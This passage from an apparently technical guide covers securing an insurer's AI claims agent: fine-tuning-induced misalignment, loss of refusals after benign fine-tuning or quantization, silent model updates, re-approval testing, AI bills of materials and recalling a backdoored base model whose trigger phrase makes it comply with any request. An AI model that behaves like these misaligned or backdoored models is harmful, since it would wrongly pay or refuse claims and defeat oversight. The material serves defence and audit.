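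The 20% figure probably overstates how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose the eight questions for their interesting answers, and that 48 questions chosen in advance gave a rate of 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein also ran the experiment twice on each of 12 open-weight models. Two models, each with over 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times, and three others did once.

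A model can score low for misalignment on the usual questions and still have changed in a way that matters to an insurer. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it raised discrimination by 18% of the gap between its starting rate and 100%. A model that had discriminated in 10% of its answers would then do so in about 26%.

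Nobody has published this experiment on insurance claims. But a file of old decisions in which staff refused valid claims resembles the insecure code in that both consist of bad answers without explanation.

### Causes and prevention

Researchers disagree about the cause. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on flawed code strengthens this feature, and unrelated questions then activate it. Others point to the intent implied by the examples, or to the training process itself. The effect may be less stable than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but a difference in answer length largely explained the recovery.

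The cheapest way to prevent misalignment is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few steps. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy without a measurable problem had already learned 93% of the task on average. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-weight Qwen model during training and doubted that early stopping would be enough. The insurer can find out whether it is enough for its own model by testing several saved copies from each run.

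Other methods act on the training itself. During training, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocks the internal features that drive the misalignment, though very long training limits the protection. Changing the pretraining data has been less successful. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model whose pretraining included extra examples of well-behaved AI was still susceptible to the misalignment.

Some popular remedies leave misalignment that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers formatted like code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful answers afterwards left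 a similar weakness. The insurer should therefore put some of its safety questions inside text that looks like a claim, because its model was trained on claims.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a serious but much smaller change.

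Harmful compliance stayed at 2.4% with a LoRA adapter trained on 100 examples but reached 44.8% with 5,000. The insurer has 20,000 examples. After the 100-example run, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests but no longer responds with a refusal.

A repaired model needs testing with the chat template it will use. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model repaired with one published method complied with 6.4% to 66.4% of harmful requests, depending on the template.

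Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that measured safety rose or fell after fine-tuning, depending on the benchmark and the evaluator. Among the medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was safer than its parent, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The insurer therefore has to measure how fine-tuning changed a model's safety, because it can't assume the model became safer or less safe.

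### Compression and merging

Compression can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests without lowering the quality scores that engineers usually check. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 compressed copies of six small models. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. None used llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, although one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed the study's wider safety checks.

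Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization shifted the safety behaviour of different models in opposite directions. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks (requests worded to get around safety training), down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%.

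Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, and the average effect was close to zero. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, and each compressed copy needs its own comparison with the original. Very low precision can also introduce bias. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that, at 3 bits, bias appeared on 6% to 21% of the test items that had shown none at full precision.

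The evidence on merging is thinner. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged pairs of safety-trained models in ten combinations, and compliance with plain harmful requests stayed near zero. But *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites an earlier finding that one misaligned parent can compromise a merged model. In its own experiment, a model trained to recognize harmful prompts lost much of that ability when merged with one trained to refuse them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes merging methods that reverse the safety loss from fine-tuning.

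### Updates behind an unchanged name

A customer of a hosted model may not know that it has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked GPT-4.1 whether to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, the same prompts sent to the same dated version produced a significantly different pattern of answers. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the preference was about four-fifths as large. The cause is unknown because Facchini had not recorded which version produced the 2025 answers.

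Published safety tests don't solve this problem. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of nine developers gave customers a way to confirm that the API was running the model described in the safety report. Facchini recommends retesting whenever the model changes instead of once a year. A customer who can't see the changes still needs a schedule, such as 20 test prompts a day, or about 600 a month.

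### A re-approval procedure

1. Freeze the new version and hash every file, including any adapter. If somebody edits a file after this, the procedure starts again.
2. Link the version to its parent and its data with a signed build record.
3. Rerun the safety and task tests in the configuration that will go live. The safety tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and pairs of claims that differ only in a name or postcode. If the weights have changed, repeat the checks for planted backdoors too.
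4. Compare the results with the approved version on the same prompts. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests on which two versions choose a different outcome, such as pay, refuse or refer. A high share isn't necessarily bad, but it tells staff which claims to read.
5. Release the new version to a small share of traffic. At 5% of 300 claims a day, it would decide 15. A fault that affects one claim in 100 has a 78% chance of occurring within ten days, but staff will notice it only if they check those decisions.
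6. Keep the old version ready, with its own template and settings. The insurer could leave it loaded on one of its eight GPUs and decide in advance which results would bring it back. If the reason for retraining was an erasure request, the old model may still contain the erased data, so it also needs a deletion date.

Engineers often want to change the model and its instructions together. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates this as the riskiest kind of change and advises testing each part separately before testing the combination.

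### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the approved version correctly refuses 98% of the requests it should refuse, such as a message asking for another customer's address. The insurer wants to know if a new version has fallen to 95%, which would mean two and a half times as many failures. The number of prompts needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

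where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives 80% power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Here the result is

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

With 50 prompts, the insurer would expect one failure from the old version and two or three from the new one. In about three comparisons out of ten, the new version would score as well as the old one or better, despite being worse. By the same formula, 50 prompts can reliably detect a decline only if the score falls to about 82% or lower.

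Finding no significant difference between the original and changed models is weak grounds for approval, because a small test rarely detects a difference even when there is one. The insurer should ask how large a fall in the refusal rate the results can rule out. If both versions refuse 98% of 585 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.6 percentage points. With 50 prompts, it is about 5.5 points.

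Running the same prompts through both versions can reduce the number needed, because the test can focus on the prompts where the versions differ. If 4% of prompts change from pass to fail and 1% change from fail to pass, about 430 prompts are enough. A few changed verdicts are normal. In Kaya's tests, even an 8-bit copy changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate.

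### Test prompts wear out

Suppose the engineers train ten candidate versions, all with a true refusal rate of 95%, and keep the one that scores best on the same 50 prompts. The chance that at least one scores 98% or better is about 96%, if their errors are independent. The version they keep looks as good as the approved model, but its true refusal rate is still 95%, the same as the other nine.

A larger test set makes such luck much rarer, but scores can still mislead if the engineers read the failures and add training examples to fix them. The next score then mostly shows whether the model has learned those prompts. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. The fixed set allows comparison over time. Someone outside the training team should hold the fresh set, run it once per release and replace any prompts that the engineers have seen.

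### Matching the test to the change

If a security fix has to wait for a two-week full retest, a known flaw stays open in the meantime. Judging answers takes up much of that time. At one minute each, 600 answers take ten hours. Automated judging is faster, but Kaya's automated judge agreed with human labels on only 78% to 90% of replies and missed a good deal of harmful content.

Light tests can also miss a decline spread over several updates. Suppose six updates each lower the refusal rate by one point, from 98% to 92%. Comparing each version with the previous one on 585 prompts gives about a 19% chance of detecting the first drop, and a smaller chance for each later one. If the insurer compares the model after the sixth update with the original, it is almost certain to detect the difference. Every re-approval should therefore compare the new version with the first approved version as well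 as the most recently approved one.

The insurer could set its tests by type of change:

| Change | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the serving software or operating system | Check the hashes; run 50 prompts to catch gross failures; release the same day | Full comparison within a week |
| New template, instructions or settings; announced update to a hosted model | Full comparison, with about 600 prompts for refusals, plus task tests | Small share of traffic for a week |
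| New compression of an approved model | The same, plus tests for bias and for refusal of harmless requests | Small share of traffic for two weeks |
| Fine-tuning, new adapter, merge or new base model | All of the above, plus backdoor checks, safety questions written like claims, and a second person's approval | Small share of traffic for a month |

A change of uncertain type belongs in the bottom row of the table. An unexpected result should also move a change to a lower row. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar rule for providers, who would log every changed component and fully re-evaluate the model when its capabilities or refusals shift past a set threshold.

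The monthly retraining falls in the bottom row, so each trial would still be running when the next month's model was ready. The insurer could retrain quarterly if its lawyers accept a longer wait for erasure, or shorten the trial when the training recipe hasn't changed and the comparison shows little difference.

When a threat requires a change to the model, the insurer can protect customers while it tests the changed model. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retraining may lag behind new threats and recommend controls outside the model that an organization can update quickly. On the day it learns of a new trick, the insurer could block it with an input filter or lower the agent's payment limit from €2,000 to €500.

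## Keeping the component record, auditing it and tracing a compromise

Once the claims agent is running, the insurer has plenty of evidence about it, but that evidence is scattered across the company. The developer's signature is on an engineer's laptop, the attestation reports are on the key server, the data team has the record of the 20,000 claims, and the approval is probably in somebody's email. If a security company announces that the base model has a backdoor, nobody can quickly list the systems that use that model.

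An AI bill of materials brings this evidence together in a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, with links that show which came from which. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

### What goes on the list

Software takes up most of the list. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference stack of 48 projects, which declare 4,664 direct dependencies, or about 97 each. Those dependencies lead to the 11,508 packages. The true figure is higher, because the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects and anything that loads only at run time, such as GPU drivers. Nobody can maintain a list that long by hand, so the build system has to generate it with each build.

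The models and datasets may need only a dozen entries, but a tool can't complete them alone because a weights file doesn't show which claims an engineer trained the model on or who approved it.

Several governments have published lists of what a record should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers ordinary software. For AI, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) added 50 elements in May, including the hash of each model, the origin of each dataset and the firmware the system depends on. The G7 list has no dedicated element for a model's signature, an attestation report or an approval. It puts a model's ancestry in a general description, where a program can't reliably find it.

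Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that the G7 list can't serve as a baseline because it is voluntary, and that some of its elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way. They propose a shorter core of names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and parents, and want suppliers to record gaps as "known unknowns". This matters in an audit because an empty field could mean that the information doesn't exist, that the supplier refused to give it, or that nobody asked.

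### The insurer's record

With invented values, the main entries might look like this:

| Component | Hash | Made from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16-bit | a20f… | Pretraining data: unknown, developer publishes only a summary | Developer's signature, checked 12 May 2026 |
| 4-bit copy | 3be8… | Base model a20f… | Rebuild matched; lineage score 0.99 |
| Household claims, version 3 | 5e0b… | The insurer's claims system | Dataset record |
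| Claims model 1.0 | 91c4… | 4-bit copy 3be8…; claims 5e0b… | Signed build record; backdoor tests; approval of 29 May 2026 |
| Trial model without branch 7 | d27a… | 4-bit copy 3be8…; part of claims 5e0b… | Build record; never approved |
| Server image | c41e… | Serving program and 640 packages | Software list; attestation report at each start |

Each piece of evidence in the record includes the hash of the thing it describes, so a program can start from 91c4… and collect the build record, the test results and the approval. A model name wouldn't work as well, since a compressed copy may have the same name as the original.

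The attestation report alone doesn't identify the model, because it contains a measurement of the server's start-up software, taken before that software checks the model. The software should log the hash of every model it loads, together with the challenge from that start's attestation report, so that an auditor can connect the machine to claims model 1.0.

The record is also worth signing, because an intruder who can edit it can hide a component. *TAIBOM* (2025) goes further by proposing a way to carry statements about integrity from the dataset through training to the running model, even when these are in separate environments.

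### CycloneDX and SPDX

Two formats dominate. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and SPDX from the Linux Foundation.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.7 | 3.0; first test version of 3.1 in January 2026 |
| Structure | A list of components with details nested inside each | A network of items joined by named relationships |
| A model's parent | An entry under "ancestors" | A "descendantOf" relationship |
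| Training data | A separate component that the model's entry refers to | A "trainedOn" relationship |
| Test results | Performance figures inside the model's entry | "testedOn" and "hasEvidence" relationships |
| Formal status | Ecma standard | Draft ISO/IEC standard |

Following the pattern in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, the core of the entry for the insurer's model would be:

```json
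{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "claims-model",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "91c4…" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "base-model-4bit",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3be8…" }]
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "household-claims-3" }]
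    }
  }
}
```

In SPDX the same facts become short statements, such as "claims model 1.0 trainedOn household claims 3". SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists the permitted verbs. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, says the new version raises the number of verbs from 59 to 76 and adds sections for hardware and operations, which would suit the insurer's servers and firmware. However, SPDX (2026) warns that features of the test version may still change.

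CycloneDX is probably easier for the insurer, since an engineer can read an entry from top to bottom. SPDX is better suited to a company with hundreds of models that often needs to follow links across them. In either format, passing a validity check is weak evidence that a record is complete. For example, the conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile concern only licences, so a record can satisfy them without naming a parent model or any training data.

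### Links that records leave out

Most existing records list components but show few of the links between them. *AgentFlow* (2026) compared three tools that generate bills of materials for AI agents. One found 971 components and another 3,615, but neither recorded any links between an agent and the model, instructions or memory it uses. The third found 141 components and 22 links, mostly from agents to models.

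Records generated from public model pages have a related weakness. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every field the format requires was filled, but fields on limitations, safety risks and the model card were often weak or empty. A generator can't supply a safety assessment that the publisher never wrote, even when it can take the model's name and version from the repository.

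Cesarano and Monperrus describe three dependencies that ordinary software manifests don't express:

- An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on.
- A search index works only with the embedding model that converted its documents into numbers.
- A prompt template assumes that the model will answer in a certain format.

Any of these can break without an error message. Suppose the insurer trains an adapter that sorts incoming post, and an engineer later replaces the base model under it with a newer release of the same shape. The adapter loads, the program runs, and some complaints start going to the wrong department. A list that contains both files would still look correct. Someone has to record the pairing and a program has to enforce it, because a longer list or a better generator would not fix the problem.

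Cesarano and Monperrus suggest an equivalent of the software lockfile, which pins the whole assembly and records which parts belong together. The insurer can write a simple one itself by including the base model's hash in the adapter's entry and preventing the serving program from starting if the base has a different hash. SPDX has no relationship specific to adapters, merges or quantization, so the insurer would record the adapter with a general relationship such as "dependsOn" and add a note.

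Some components are missing from the component list because no file declares them. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) points to software inherited from a container's base image and to components that appear only when the system runs. It recommends comparing the list with what the running system loads.

Customers of hosted models have no weights to hash, which leaves another gap in the record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a particular version of its API. None of the developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered such proof, so for now most customers would have to write "unknown" in that field.

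### Recalling a base model

Suppose that on Tuesday 3 November a security company publishes the hash (a20f…) of a backdoored base model. A trigger phrase makes the model agree to any request in the surrounding text. The insurer's agent has been deciding 300 claims a day since 1 June, first with claims model 1.0 and since October with a retrained version, 1.1.

1. Find every descendant. A program looks for entries that name a20f… as a parent, then for entries that name those, and repeats until it finds nothing new. The first pass finds the 4-bit copy. The second finds claims models 1.0 and 1.1, the trial model and the adapter that sorts post. The third finds version 4 of the claims file, because model 1.0 made some of the decisions in it. Training a clean model on those decisions could teach it the same fault. The insurer also has to search disks, backups and container images for the affected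 hashes, and run a lineage test on any model file without an entry. A model distilled from an affected one would pass that test, so engineers should also say whether they have trained anything on the claims model's answers.
2. Stop loading the affected models. The key server removes their hashes from its approved list and withholds their decryption keys. This doesn't affect a copy already in memory, so staff save the logs and then shut down the running servers. They keep one encrypted copy of each model offline as evidence.
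3. Revoke the approvals. The insurer's signature on model 1.1 will still verify, because a signature stays mathematically valid whatever anyone later learns about the file. Revoking the signing certificate would be a crude remedy, since it could also block sound models signed with the same key. The deployment check therefore needs a list of banned hashes as well as a signature check.
4. Replace exposed credentials. A backdoor in the weights can misuse only what the harness gives the agent, such as access to policies and payments. A malicious package like the one in the LiteLLM attack can read every secret on the machine, so it requires a much wider replacement. In both cases, staff should issue new credentials after the affected system has stopped, or the new ones may leak too.
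5. Restore a version known to be unaffected. Going back to model 1.0 wouldn't help, because it comes from the same base. The insurer needs its second model, from another developer, with the template, instructions and settings it was tested with. First it should check that the second model doesn't share the faulty base, which its seller may not have disclosed. Until the second model is running, staff handle urgent claims.
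6. Review past decisions. From 1 June to 2 November there were about 110 working days, so the agent decided about 33,000 claims.

The review is quick if the trigger is public. The insurer searches the original claims for the phrase, including the text of attachments, and staff read every match. If nobody knows the trigger, the insurer can run all 33,000 claims through the second model and review those on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 4%, staff have 1,320 claims to read. At ten minutes each, the work takes 220 hours, or about two weeks for three people.

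This method misses false claims that the second model also approves, so the insurer should add a random sample. If fraudsters obtained five payments a day of €1,900 each, there would be 550 false claims, or one in 60, and a loss of about €1.05 million. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about five false claims and would have a 99% chance of containing at least one. Staff would still have to recognize a false claim when they read it, which may require calling the builder who supposedly repaired the roof.

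The sample should include refusals. Fraud investigators naturally look at payments, but a backdoor could also have made the agent reject honest claims.

### What a recall cannot undo

Some payments can't be recovered, and replacing an access key doesn't retrieve data that someone has already copied. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused in June may have borrowed money for repairs or given up on the claim. The insurer can pay her now, with interest, if it still has her file. If it erased the file at her request, it may be unable to review the decision.

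The developer is in a worse position than the insurer because, like LAION, it has no list of everyone who built on its work. It can still withdraw the base model and publish the affected hashes. A public register of derived models would help, but only for developers willing to join it.

Even within one company, a recall can only follow links that somebody recorded beforehand. The insurer should practise once a year by picking a component at random, timing how long it takes to find every descendant, and checking the result against what is on its servers.

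### Do any standards require these controls?

Truong argues that no current regulation, framework or certification scheme "explicitly mandates substrate-layer governance controls for AI agent systems". Because that paper defines "substrate" differently, the table tests the claim against the three areas of weights, machines and training data instead:

| Text | Weights | Machines | Training data | Whom it binds |
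|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against model poisoning, where appropriate | Resilience against attacks on the system | Measures against data poisoning, where appropriate | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model | Adequate cybersecurity for its physical infrastructure | Not named in the cybersecurity duty | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
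| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Detailed, mainly against theft | Yes | Checks for tampering | Companies that sign it |
| NIST secure-development profile, SP 800-218A | Protection from unauthorized access and changes | Development environments only | Checks for poisoning and tampering | Nobody by itself |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody by itself; NIST began drafting them in 2025 |
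| ISO/IEC 42001 | Through general life-cycle controls | Documentation of computing resources | Quality and provenance | Organizations that choose certification |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Organizations that adopt it or accept it in a contract |

Truong's claim is too strong for these three areas. Articles 15 and 55 are law and together cover all three. They apply to agents as they do to any other system or model in their scope. The Controls Matrix also explicitly requires such controls, although an industry framework binds only those who adopt it.

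The claim holds up better for agents. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't mention them. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that regulation tends to address the technology that existed when legislators drafted it. NIST's overlays are an exception because the plan includes separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but they are only guidance. Truong is also right that an organization can meet every binding requirement and still leave large gaps.

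The insurer, for example, probably falls outside both articles. The code of practice does little to protect it from a tampered download, because the security commitment mostly covers theft of unreleased weights and ends when a developer publishes them. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to exclude a control if it gives a reason, so an auditor should read the list of exclusions before the certificate.

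General financial law is stricter. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, requires them to keep an inventory of their information technology and its dependencies, manage the risks of outside suppliers and report major incidents. Those duties cover the rented servers and the software on them. The law doesn't mention model weights or fine-tuning data, but an insurer would struggle to justify omitting a claims-paying system from its inventory.

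No text in the table requires an AI bill of materials by that name. The AI Act comes close for high-risk systems because its Annex IV requires documentation of software components, training data and its origin, as Friedman and Leiserson note. In *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the voluntary G7 list to influence contracts and procurement. Card payments offer a precedent, because the security standard for handling card data requires an inventory of third-party software even though no government wrote it. The insurer can ask its suppliers for a similar inventory without waiting for a law.

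### What an auditor should accept

Four kinds of evidence often appear side by side in an audit file, although they differ greatly in strength:

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Somebody decided that a check should happen | Nobody performs the check |
| Log | A system recorded that the check ran | An administrator edited the log, or the check passes everything |
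| Reproduced check | The auditor got the same result from the same files | Production uses different files |
| Hardware-signed report | A machine started with certain software | Someone forged it with a stolen key, or an intruder took over after start-up |

A hardware-signed report is the strongest of the four for showing what a machine started with, but it does not help with poisoned data. The auditor should therefore write down the claim before deciding which evidence could support it.

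Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, usefully distinguishes evidence that is present but incomplete, then complete but insufficient for the claim, then sufficient but tied to an old version. Even good evidence doesn't authorize a release unless someone with the right authority has approved that exact version. Koch developed the scheme for engineering work by AI agents and doesn't claim to have shown that it makes production safer, but the distinctions apply equally well to a claims model.

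In the insurer's case, the auditor might receive a signed approval, full test results and a clean attestation report. The approval and the tests are for 91c4…, the hash of model 1.0, but the log shows that the server loaded model 1.1. All the documents are authentic, but they don't show that anyone approved the model now deciding claims. The auditor should compare hashes and dates, which takes a few minutes, before reading the test results.

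The bill of materials needs checking too. Koch notes that a list of components can't establish that a system meets its requirements. The auditor can test the list's accuracy by choosing ten files on the production server and looking for them in the list, then choosing ten entries from the list and looking for them on the server. The first check finds components that nobody recorded, and the second finds entries that are out of date.

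A check that has never failed may not be working, so an auditor should ask to see one fail. One question for each area is usually enough to expose a control that exists only on paper:

- Weights: "Will you change one byte in a copy of the production model and try to deploy it on a test server while I watch?" If the model loads, the signature policy has no effect, however well written it is.
- Machines: "Which server did your attestation check last refuse, and what did you do next?" If staff can't name one, they should start a test server with debugging switched on and show that the key server withholds the key.
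- Training data: "Here is the number of one claim. Which models did you train on it, and where is every copy now?" For claim 8,114, which the insurer erased in September, the answer should include the trial model on the test server and the backups. If the data team names only the model in production, its deletion procedure doesn't work.
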